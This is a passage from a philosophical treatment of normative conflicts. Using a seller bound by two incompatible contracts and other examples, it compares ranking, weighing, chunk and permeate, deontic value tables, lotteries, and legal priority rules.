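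One reason to prefer judgement to a fixed ranking is that which kind of duty matters more can vary from case to case. The doctor who misses lunch with a friend to treat an injured cyclist is right to put helping people above keeping a promise. Even Priest, who thinks some moral conflicts have no solution, agrees that saving a life obviously outweighs a fairly minor promise. But suppose that the next day the doctor has promised to drive the same friend to dialysis, and a stranger with a scratched finger asks her to stop and find him a plaster. The promise now matters more, so no fixed ranking of helping and promise-keeping gives the right answer on both days.

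More specific norms would fix the ranking for these two days. For example, life-saving help could rank above promises about lunch, and promises about dialysis above help with scratches. But if every new case requires a new entry, the doctor can't use the ranking to decide what to do, because she has to judge each case before she can write its entry.

Ross also used a numerical example to argue that promises have a weight of their own. Suppose keeping a promise to one man would produce 1,000 units of good for him, while doing something else would produce 1,001 units for another man, to whom you have promised nothing. Ross thought it was not obvious that you ought to break the promise for one extra unit, though a much greater difference might justify it. He did not say how much greater, and he probably thought there was no general answer.

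Under Ross's method, the seller compares everything relevant about the two deliveries. Each keeps one promise and breaks another, but only delivery to Ann also gets a patient to hospital, so it is probably the seller's actual duty. Horty's ranking leads to the same act, but under Ross's method the seller first judges what to do on Friday, and a ranking of the two contracts would only record that judgement.

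This freedom makes Ross's method poorly suited to some purposes. Two drivers approaching a junction need to know who goes first, and they have no time to weigh the prima facie rightness of each option. A judge who uses the method can also publish little that would help the next seller predict the judge's decision. Fixed priority rules can be worth having even if they sometimes give a worse answer than good judgement would.

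### One conflict under four choice rules

The choice between ranking and weighing can change what the seller ought to do. Take again the case in which she has also promised Ben's brother that Ben will get the car. Her three norms about the car are:

- **Norm 1:** Ann's contract
- **Norm 2:** Ben's contract
- **Norm 3:** the promise to Ben's brother

Option *x* is to deliver to Ben, which breaks norm 1, and option *y* is to deliver to Ann, which breaks norms 2 and 3. The disjunctive account allows both options, but each of the following rules selects one. Under a weighing rule, the seller chooses the option whose broken norms have the lower total weight. The weights used here are only illustrative.

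| Choice rule | Option *x* | Option *y* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking: norm 1, then 2, then 3 | Breaks the highest norm | Keeps the highest norm | *y* |
| Weights of 5, 3 and 3 | 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 | *x* |
| Weights of 7, 3 and 3 | 7 | 3 + 3 = 6 | *y* |
| Counting breaches | 1 | 2 | *x* |

Strict ranking requires the least information, since the seller only has to put the norms in order. But it assumes that no number of lower norms can outweigh a higher one. Even if she had promised a hundred of Ben's relatives that he would get the car, she would still have to deliver it to Ann. That might be right if Ann would die without the car, but it is harder to believe if she would only have to reschedule a check-up.

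The weights of 5, 3 and 3 agree with the ranking of norm 1 as the most important single norm, but they still favour *x* because the other two norms have a combined weight of 6. If norm 1 weighs 7 instead, it outweighs them. The ranking is the same in both cases, so a person who knows only the ranking can't tell whether norm 1 outweighs the other two combined.

Weighing therefore assumes that the seller can say how much each norm matters compared with the others. She can use any unit, since multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change the choice: 70 is still more than 60. But adding the same amount to each weight can change it. If 7, 3 and 3 become 9, 5 and 5, the total for option *x* rises from 7 to 9 and the total for option *y* rises from 6 to 10. Option *x* now has the lower total, so the choice changes from *y* to *x*. The totals are meaningful only if zero stands for a norm that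 doesn't matter at all.

Adding the weights also assumes that how bad one breach is doesn't depend on which other norms the seller breaks. This is doubtful for the contract with Ben and the promise to his brother. The brother mainly wants Ben to have the car, so the promise largely repeats the contract. If breaking the promise adds only 1 to the weight of breaking Ben's contract, option *y* has a total weight of 4. Then the seller should choose *y* even if Ann's contract keeps its original weight of 5.

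Counting breaches gives the same result as giving every norm a weight of 1, so it is no more neutral than using weights. It also makes the result depend on how people write their contracts. Suppose Ann's contract lists separate duties to hand over the car, the keys and the registration papers. Delivery to Ben now breaks three norms and delivery to Ann breaks two, so under this rule the seller should choose Ann. But a longer contract for the same car doesn't seem to give Ann a stronger claim.

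She could try to avoid inventing weights by using the damages she would owe. If failing Ann would cost $700 and failing Ben would cost $300, she would deliver to Ann. Damages are measured in dollars, and a court can check the amount. However, they count only losses that money can make good. If they don't cover what Ann loses by missing her appointment, they understate the reason to deliver to her.

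### Chunk and permeate

Chunk and permeate, which Priest and Bryson Brown first proposed in 2004, is a method for reasoning from conflicting assumptions without ranking or weighing them. *Note on paraconsistency and reasoning about fractions* (2014) describes it as dividing an inconsistent collection of premises into consistent parts, or chunks, and letting only certain information pass from one chunk to another. The conclusions of one chunk, the output chunk, are the conclusions of the whole.

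The procedure has four steps:

1. Work out what follows in each chunk.
2. Pass on the conclusions that the filter between two chunks allows.
3. Add them to the premises of the chunk that receives them, and work out what follows now.
4. Repeat this until nothing new passes, and read the results from the output chunk.

Brown and Priest designed the method for the early calculus, which treated an infinitely small quantity, ε, as both zero and not zero. To find the slope of the curve *t*², one starts in a chunk where ε is not zero, so that one can divide by it:

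((*t* + ε)² − *t*²) / ε = 2*t* + ε

This result passes to the output chunk, where ε is zero, so the slope is 2*t*. The assumption that ε is not zero must not pass, because it would contradict the output chunk's assumption that ε is zero.

Priest applied the method to relations between legal systems in *Where Laws Conflict* (2017). The book it appeared in, *Law and the New Logics*, also applies the method to English common law and Equity, a separate body of rules that developed alongside it. A trust illustrates how this can work. Suppose a man holds a house on trust for his niece. At common law he owns the house and may evict her, but in Equity he must use it for her benefit. The common law chunk can pass on the conclusion that he holds the title and withhold the conclusion that he may evict her. The Equity chunk, which provides the output, adds that a person who holds a title on trust must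 use it for the beneficiary, so he must let her stay.

The seller can use the same structure. One chunk contains Ann's contract, another contains Ben's, and both include the fact that the car can go to only one buyer. Each chunk is consistent. The output chunk contains the promise to Cal. Suppose Ann's chunk may pass on the duty to deliver, while Ben's may pass on only a duty to compensate him if he doesn't get the car. The output is then that the seller ought to deliver to Ann, compensate Ben and return Cal's tool, which is a sensible plan.

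But if we swap the filters, the seller ought to deliver to Ben and compensate Ann. If both filters let the duty to deliver through, the original conflict reappears in the output chunk. The method keeps the reasoning orderly once someone has chosen the filters, but choosing them amounts to choosing between Ann and Ben. For the trust, English law supplies the filter, because courts settled long ago that Equity prevails over the common law where they conflict. There is no similar rule for the seller's two contracts.

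### Tables for acts that are both required and forbidden

In 2016, Piotr Kulicki and Robert Trypuz developed three logics that assign values to acts instead of statements. In the simplest, an act is obligatory, forbidden or neutral, and a table gives the result of combining two values. *A Realistic View on Normative Conflicts* compares the three logics and adds a fourth.

In the standard example, from Sophocles, Antigone's brother Polyneices has died attacking Thebes. Creon, the city's ruler, forbids anyone to bury him, but the gods require Antigone to bury him. The systems assign different statuses to an act that one source requires and another forbids.

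| System | Combined status of the act | Burying Polyneices |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Optimistic | Obligatory | Obligatory |
| Neutral | Conflicting, which counts as neutral | Neither purely obligatory nor purely forbidden |
| Realistic | Conflicting, unless one source ranks higher | Conflicting, if nothing ranks Creon against the gods |

The result Antigone gets from the pessimistic and optimistic tables depends on how she describes her options. Leaving her brother unburied, like burying him, is an act that one source requires and the other forbids. If she enters leaving him unburied in the pessimistic table instead, that act is forbidden, so she has to bury him. The optimistic table has a similar problem, since it makes both burying him and leaving him unburied obligatory.

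One could require people to enter only positive acts, such as burying someone or delivering a car. Under the pessimistic table, one should then not do any act that is both required and forbidden. By inheritance, Ben's contract forbids delivery to Ann and Ann's contract forbids delivery to Ben, so both deliveries are forbidden. This rule is bad for the seller, who would have to keep the car and break both contracts. Under the optimistic table, the seller would have to deliver the car to both Ann and Ben.

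The neutral system avoids these results by not choosing. *A Realistic View on Normative Conflicts* objects that this makes a conflict look like a free choice. In the paper's example, Richard has promised his friends to be in the centre of Bayreuth at three o'clock and his supervisor to be at the university at the same time. If being in the centre counts as neutral, his situation looks the same as that of someone deciding whether to take a walk there. Richard then has no reason to sort out the conflict or plan better next time.

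The realistic system still marks such an act as conflicting and records which source requires it and which forbids it. If the sources are ranked, the higher one determines the act's combined status, so if the gods outrank Creon, Antigone ought to bury her brother. The paper distinguishes this from a conflict within a single source. Antigone can obey either the gods or Creon, but nobody can obey a code that both requires and forbids the same burial. Someone then has to revise the code or add a priority rule for its individual norms.

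The system's table for ranked sources gives an act the status it has in the higher source, even when that status is neutral. Suppose statutes outrank promises, and no statute covers Cal's tool. The seller's promise makes returning the tool obligatory, but returning it is neutral under the statutes, so its combined status is neutral. Her duty to Cal disappears even though nothing conflicted with it. It would be better to use the ranking only when one source requires what the other forbids.

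### Overriding a norm and cancelling it

Choice rules also differ in whether the losing norm still applies. A rule overrides a norm if it selects an act that breaks the norm but leaves it in force, and cancels the norm if it makes an exception, so that the norm no longer applies and the act doesn't break it.

Suppose the seller delivers to Ann because of her appointment. The appointment has overridden Ben's contract, but the contract is still in force, and he can sue for breach. If Ben instead releases the seller from the contract on Thursday, he has cancelled it, and she owes him nothing on Friday. Under Priest's default test for legal cases, a norm is overridden rather than cancelled if a court would still hold the person in default for breaking it.

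| Choice rule or device | Effect on the norm that loses |
|---|---|
| Higher, later or more specific law, read as an exception | Cancels it in that case |
| A judge's ruling in Jan's case | Cancels it in such cases from then on |
| Horty's ranking of defaults | Overrides it |
| Ross's judgement about a case | Overrides it |
| Strict ranking, weighing or counting of breaches | Overrides it |
| Chunk and permeate | Leaves it in force in its own chunk |
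| Pessimistic or optimistic table | Cancels it in the combined status |
| Neutral table | Cancels both norms in the combined status |
| Realistic table | Cancels the lower norm in the combined status, or keeps both if they are unranked |

Legal priority rules usually cancel the losing norm's application to a case rather than outweigh it. When the owner changes his plates on a Sunday under the later law, he commits no offence under the ban on Sunday work. Hans Kelsen explained such cases by derogation, meaning that one of the conflicting norms loses its validity. Another view is that both laws stay valid and the priority rule only determines which one applies. If the legislature then repeals the law on plates, the ban applies to changing plates again on the second view, but on Kelsen's view the part of the ban that lost its validity does not automatically return.

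Horty's theory can represent both outranked reasons and removed ones. When Ann's default defeats Ben's, the condition of Ben's default still holds, and Horty counts it as a reason for delivering to Ben. He also allows defaults that exclude other defaults from consideration. If Ben releases the seller, such a default can remove Ben's contract from her reasoning, even if nothing outranks it.

The ranking creates a problem for anyone who, like Priest, wants to keep both duties. In Horty's theory, the only acceptable set is now the one containing delivery to Ann. If O describes what holds in that set, O*b* is no longer true, leaving only a reason to deliver to Ben. Williams made a similar complaint about Ross. The seller's lawyer can avoid the problem by keeping O*a* and O*b* as descriptions of the two contracts and using the ranking only to select an act.

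Chunk and permeate leaves Ben's contract in force in its own chunk, but this helps him little unless the filter also lets through his right to compensation. The pessimistic and optimistic tables are worse for him, because when they give an act the combined status "obligatory" or "forbidden", they keep no record that anyone had a claim to the opposite. If the seller chooses Ann because of the hospital, the seller therefore needs a rule that overrides Ben's contract without cancelling it, since cancelling it would leave him with neither a car nor a claim to compensation.

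## Ties, clashing priority rules and the charge that tolerance is idle

Ann's hospital appointment gave the seller a reason to put her contract first. Suppose the hospital cancels the appointment and Ben gives up racing, so that both buyers want the car for the same drive to work. The contracts have the same date, price and terms, and neither buyer would lose more than the other. The choice rules that favoured Ann no longer give the seller a reason to choose either buyer over the other.

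Marcus's example of twins, only one of whom an agent can save, is even harder to settle with a priority rule than the two contracts, which are separate norms that somebody could rank. Both duties to the twins come from the single norm of saving life, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it makes no sense to say that a norm overrides itself. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong calls such conflicts symmetrical. Weighing doesn't help either, because the totals are the same on both sides. Greenspan takes Marcus to deny that the agent's problem is uncertainty about whom to save. Even someone who knew everything about both twins would have no basis for choosing between them.

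### Equal, incomparable or on a par

When neither option is better, the two may or may not be equal. A simple test is to improve one option slightly and see whether that settles the choice. Suppose Ben offers to collect the car, which would save the seller a twenty-minute drive. If nothing else separates the buyers, his offer seems a good enough reason to choose him, so the two options were probably equal before he made it.

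The case of Sartre's student is different. Suppose he learns that his mother also needs someone to carry her shopping. If his reasons for staying with her and for joining the Free French had been exactly equal, this extra reason would mean that he ought to stay, but hardly anyone would think it does.

Tucker (2023), in *Parity, Pluralism, and Permissible Partiality*, shows what follows from treating such reasons as equal. In his example, the only way to save five strangers is to beat up a man, Jerry, and it is arguably permissible either to do so or to leave him alone. Now suppose that saving the five also requires insulting Jerry.

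1. The reason to save the five and the reason not to beat up Jerry have equal weight (assumption).
2. The reason not to beat up and insult him is weightier than the reason not to beat him up.
3. Whatever is weightier than one of two equal reasons is weightier than the other.
4. The reason not to beat up and insult him is therefore weightier than the reason to save the five.

If people must do what they have weightier reason to do, the insult means the agent must now let five people die. That is hard to believe, so the reasons were probably not equal. Yet the insult does matter, because if the agent could save the five with or without insulting Jerry, she ought not to insult him.

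Joseph Raz concluded from cases like the student's that some options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better, they are not equal, and there is no other way to compare them. Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". *Parity and Comparability* divides her case into three steps: some pairs of options stand in none of the usual three relations, these options are nevertheless comparable, and the difficulty is not just that words like "better" are vague.

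The second step relies on a chain of small changes. Suppose the student's mother has twenty relatives living with her and would hardly notice his absence. Joining the Free French is then clearly better than staying. The relatives then move out one at a time until he is her only consolation. It is hard to believe that losing one relative could make two comparable options incomparable. If no single departure does, the options are still comparable at the end.

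*Parity and Comparability* objects that this step begs the question, since someone who believes in incomparability need not accept that small changes preserve comparability. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable with", much as the old puzzle about a heap of sand exploits the vagueness of "heap". Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but nobody concludes that a single grain is a heap.

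Another weakness of the small-improvement test is that ignorance can produce the same result. The student may be unsure how much difference he would make to the war. If so, he could be unmoved by the shopping because he doesn't know which option is better, even though one of them is.

These distinctions affect how a person should treat minor reasons. If two options are equal, a twenty-minute drive can decide between them. If they are incomparable or on a par, an agent who lets the drive decide gives it too much importance. A weighing rule that gives every norm a single number cannot represent the student's position, because two numbers must be equal or one must be greater. A rule could instead use ranges, say 40 to 60 for staying and 45 to 65 for fighting, and select an act only when the ranges do not overlap. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that even ranges cannot represent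 parity.

Another solution, from Tucker, is to give each reason more than one weight. For example, the reason to save the five might be strong enough to make beating up Jerry permissible but too weak to make it obligatory. Tucker prefers this to parity partly because it also explains why people may go out to dinner when they could do more good by feeding five strangers. If the reason to donate were simply weightier, and people had to follow the weightier reason, nobody could permissibly eat out.

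Philosophers also use the word "incommensurable" for some conflicts that have a clear answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, James Griffin applied it to "trumping", where any amount of one value outranks any amount of another. The strict ranking that put Ann ahead of a hundred of Ben's relatives is an example. In a weaker form, which Griffin called discontinuity, enough of one value outranks any amount of another. For instance, saving Ann's life might outrank any number of promises about cars.

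### Picking and drawing lots

An agent who cannot find a better option may still choose rationally. Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, argues that even a choice between incomparable options can be justified. In the twins' case, the agent has a good reason to save somebody, and both twins may die while the agent looks for a further reason to save one in particular. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, if two people are drowning and a rescuer can reach only one, few would say that she does wrong whichever she saves.

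So the seller may simply pick a buyer. But people seldom pick at random. If Ben lives next door, she will have to face him afterwards, and this will probably influence her even if she thinks she is just picking. Tossing a coin removes that influence. The seller can also tell Ann about the toss, and Ann may mind less about losing the car if she had the same chance as Ben.

John Broome defended lotteries as fair. When several people have equal claims to something that cannot be shared, an equal chance gives each of them a partial substitute for it. This supports a lottery only if the claims are equal. If Ann still needed the car to get to hospital and Ben still wanted it for a race, a coin toss would be unfair to her. A lottery also takes time, which the seller has on Thursday but a rescuer in the water does not. A lottery would spare Sophie from deciding which child to condemn, but she would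 still have to give the guard a name.

A coin seems less suitable for Sartre's student, because equal chances are a good way to treat equal claims, and the claims on him are not equal. He might do better to ask which choice he could stand by in ten years. If he still has no answer when he has to decide, tossing a coin is no worse than picking an option without a reason.

Suppose the seller tosses the coin and Ben wins. She has treated the buyers fairly, but she has not performed her contract with Ann, which was for a car rather than a 50% chance of getting one. By the default test, a court would still find the seller in breach, and she owes Ann the same compensation as if she had favoured her neighbour. The only difference is that she has no favouritism to apologise for.

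If both buyers had agreed beforehand to accept the result of the toss, Ann would have exchanged her right to the car for a chance of getting it, and losing would end her claim to delivery. The twins have made no such agreement. A lottery satisfies both their claims if each is owed only fair treatment, but it leaves one duty unmet if the agent ought to save each of them, as Marcus believes.

The toss can also create a new reason. Once the seller has told both buyers that she will abide by it and Ben has won, she would wrong him by tossing again because she disliked the result. Winning slightly strengthens his claim, and if the contracts were exactly equal, that is enough to break the tie.

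### An ambulance and a ship

When several priority rules apply, they can select different norms. Carpentier (2020), in *Kelsen on Derogation and Normative Conflicts*, gives the example of a law that admits vehicles to a park only between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. A second law admits ambulances on duty at all hours. A third law, passed months later, repeals the first and bans vehicles from the park at all times. If an ambulance on duty arrives at noon, the rule that prefers the later law keeps it out, while the rule that prefers the more specific law lets it in.

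Lawyers often favour an earlier specific law over a later general one. *Is Lex Posterior Necessary in Legal Systems?* (Relac, 2025) cites the Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio on this view. Favouring the earlier law makes sense if the legislators who banned vehicles were thinking of ordinary traffic. But if they passed the ban because an ambulance had just run over a child in the park, the ban should surely prevail. International lawyers disagree about which rule should take priority for treaties. Some put the later-law rule first because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties includes it but not the rule about specific treaties. Others prefer whichever rule better reflects what the states intended.

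Brewka's *Well-Founded Semantics for Extended Logic Programs with Dynamic Preferences* formalizes an American legal example. A woman has a security interest in a ship, that is, a lender's claim on it in case the borrower doesn't pay. She wants to know whether this interest is "perfected", meaning roughly that it holds against other creditors. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a state law, her possession of the ship is enough. Under the Ship Mortgage Act, a federal law, she must file a financing statement, which she has not done. The state law is more recent, but the federal law has higher authority.

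Brewka writes both laws and both priority rules as defaults. Without a further ranking, the two laws block each other and so do the two priority rules, so the system derives nothing beyond the facts. He then adds that the higher-law rule comes before the later-law rule, and the answer follows in stages:

1. The higher-law rule prevails over the later-law rule.
2. The Ship Mortgage Act therefore prevails over the Uniform Commercial Code.
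3. The security interest is therefore not perfected.

Carpentier uses the clash over the ambulance to argue against Kelsen's view that a law loses its validity when another law takes priority over it. On that view, the exemption for ambulances would be both valid and invalid. If priority rules only determine which law judges should apply, the judge faces a conflict of obligations rather than a contradiction.

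### Where the ranking of rules can stop

Brewka resolved the clash by adding a rule about priority rules, but such a rule can conflict with another of its kind. Suppose a constitution provides that higher law prevails over later law, and a later statute provides the reverse. Each provision prevails under the rule it states, the constitution's because it is higher and the statute's because it is later. A judge therefore needs some other way to rank them, and whatever rule he uses may also conflict with another.

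Brewka also considers the opposite case, in which each of two rules gives priority to the other. An earlier version of his system produced no acceptable set of conclusions for such a pair. The newer version derives no ranking from them and continues with the rest, which seems better.

The regress would end if logic supplied one of the priority rules. In 1914 Kelsen thought that logic required a later norm to prevail over an earlier one in the same system, but he later abandoned this view. As Relac explains, letting the earlier norm prevail would remove the inconsistency just as well. Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin defend the weaker claim that without the later-law rule, no authority would have the power to change the law. The usual reply is that a legislature can change the law by expressly repealing old laws.

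So people have to supply the stopping point. A legislature could lay down a fixed order in which judges first compare the rank of two laws, then ask whether one is more specific, and finally compare their dates. This lets the ambulance in and gives the Ship Mortgage Act priority. It still doesn't settle every case. Suppose three statutes about the park each send people to a different gate:

| Year | Who the statute covers | Gate |
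|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Ambulances | North |
| 2000 | Anyone on official business | East |
| 2010 | All vehicles | South |

An ambulance arrives on official business. The 1990 statute prevails over the 2010 statute because it is more specific, so the north gate beats the south gate. The 2010 statute prevails over the 2000 statute because it is later and neither is a special case of the other, so the south gate beats the east gate. The 2000 statute prevails over the 1990 statute for the same reason, so the east gate beats the north gate.

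Courts usually stop the regress through practice. Carpentier thinks that because judges always face conflicts, at least one priority rule will emerge in any legal system, if only through custom. British judges, for example, have developed a doctrine under which some statutes have constitutional importance, and a later ordinary statute does not prevail over them merely because it is later. Relac describes another possibility, in which the court must ask the legislature whether it meant to repeal the earlier law. A final court of appeal can also end the matter because nobody can appeal further, so the ambulance driver will know which gate to use, even though the decision may be a bad one.

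A private person has no final court and doesn't need one. The seller can stop when she judges that one consideration matters more than another in the case in front of her. She doesn't need a further rule to justify that judgement, because applying a rule also takes judgement. If every judgement needed a further rule to justify it, nobody could follow any rule.

### The argument from idleness

Suppose the seller has found her stopping point. The hospital has restored Ann's appointment, and the seller's choice rule selects delivery to Ann. It may now seem pointless that she accepted both duties, since she could have adopted consistent norms that led to the same delivery. The objection runs as follows:

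1. The seller accepts O*a* and O*b*, together with a choice rule that selects *a*.
2. For any choice rule, there is a consistent set of norms with exceptions that requires the same acts in every situation.
3. The purpose of norms is to settle what people do.
4. If two sets of norms serve their purpose equally well, people should prefer the one that is consistent and needs no special logic.
5. The seller should therefore adopt the consistent set, and accepting both duties does no work.

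Premise 2 is easy to prove. For each possible situation, we can take the act that the choice rule selects and write the norm "In this situation, do this act." No two of these norms can conflict, because each situation has only one. Where the rule leaves a tie, the norm requires one act or the other. A shorter code might say "Deliver to Ben, unless another buyer of the same car needs it for medical care." Alan Donagan held a view of this kind about morality. He thought that moral rules hold absolutely and that apparent exceptions come from unstated conditions already built into them.

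Defenders of conflicting duties can reply that nobody can list all the exceptions in advance. The exception for medical care needs an exception of its own if Ann could easily take a taxi, and perhaps another if Ben is a surgeon who has no other way to reach his patients. Premise 2 guarantees that a complete code exists, but not that anyone could write or learn it. The objector can avoid the list by writing one open exception, "unless another duty matters more". But to apply it, the seller has to identify and compare the other duties, as she was already doing.

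Another reply is that the losing norm still gives the seller a reason to make amends. An exception for medical need would cancel Ben's contract in this case instead of overriding it, and it is then unclear why the seller owes him more than she owes any passer-by who wanted the car. The objector can add a norm that requires her to compensate Ben whenever the exception applies. This produces the right payment, but each exception needs a similar norm, and the only apparent reason for adding this one is that Ben had a claim.

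If Ann releases the seller on Thursday, Ben's contract prevails again, and the seller ought to deliver to Ben without needing a new contract. An earlier statute can likewise apply again once the legislature repeals the later one. This is a good objection to treating an exception as deleting part of a norm. It doesn't refute a code with conditional exceptions, because an exception for buyers with a medical need stops applying when no such buyer remains.

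The remaining reply, that invented exceptions misreport the norms, seems the most persuasive. Ben's contract contains no clause about anybody's health, and a lawyer who told him that it did would be wrong. *Normative Conflict in Legal Systems* (1985) denies both that the norms of a legal system are necessarily consistent and that consistency is an ideal for them. This challenges premise 3. People use norms to decide what to do, but also to state what they have agreed and what a court can enforce. Two codes can require the same delivery and still differ about what the seller signed.

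### Pro tanto reasons

These replies work against a code of exceptions, but a consistent theory can instead treat each contract as a pro tanto reason, which counts in favour of an act but may lose to a stronger reason. Ross's prima facie duties are the best-known version. The seller has a reason to deliver to Ann and a reason to deliver to Ben, and what she ought to do overall depends on which is stronger. A reason for an act does not contradict a reason against it, any more than an argument for buying a house contradicts an argument against it.

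This theory secures everything that the four replies asked for.

| What the theory must allow for | Code with exceptions | Pro tanto reasons | Both duties and a choice rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen cases | Needs a new exception or an open one | The seller weighs the new reason | The seller applies the choice rule |
| Compensation for Ben | Needs a separate norm | His contract still counts | His contract still binds |
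| Ann releases the seller | Works if the exception is conditional | Ben's reason prevails | Ben's contract prevails |
| A correct report of Ben's contract | No | Yes, as a reason | Yes, as a duty |

Someone who keeps both duties might answer that she needs her logic before she has a choice rule. On Tuesday the seller has not yet compared the buyers, so nobody can say which exceptions a consistent code should contain, but she still has to work out what she owes Cal. This is true, but the seller could equally well list her reasons on Tuesday and weigh them on Thursday.

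The theory can do without a paraconsistent logic, but it cannot use standard deontic logic for reasons. If reasons obeyed both inheritance and aggregation, deontic explosion would return in a new form, and the seller would have a reason to do anything. The natural solution is to give up aggregation for reasons. But then Cal's two notes about his tool no longer combine to give her a reason to return it by hand, unless a restricted form of aggregation restores that result, as in the adaptive version of Goble's P.

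The theory of reasons also gives a different account of ties. If the reasons to save each twin are equal, the agent ought overall to save one or the other, and she does nothing wrong by saving either. Marcus would say that she fails in a duty whatever she does. The theory of reasons seems more plausible about the twins, since the rescuer did all she could. It is less natural for a seller bound by two equal contracts. A court that orders the seller to compensate Ann holds that the seller broke a binding contract, not merely that she had a reason to deliver. A defender can reply that legal duties provide reasons but are not themselves reasons of this kind. But the law still imposes two duties that the seller cannot both meet, and her lawyer has to reason about them without deriving an unrelated duty, such as a duty to shoot someone.

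Jan's constitution is the hardest case for the theory. The polling officer can have a reason to admit her and a reason to turn her away, but these reasons don't settle whether she has the right to vote, and people don't ordinarily think of having a right as a matter of weight. A defender of the theory could say that one clause supports her claim, the other opposes it, and the law contains no further answer until a judge provides one. Priest would say that both clauses are valid law, so she has the right and also lacks it. If Priest is correct, accepting the contradiction serves a purpose, because the law as it stood when she arrived can't be stated accurately without it. On either account, the officer still needs a choice rule to decide whether to give her a ballot paper.
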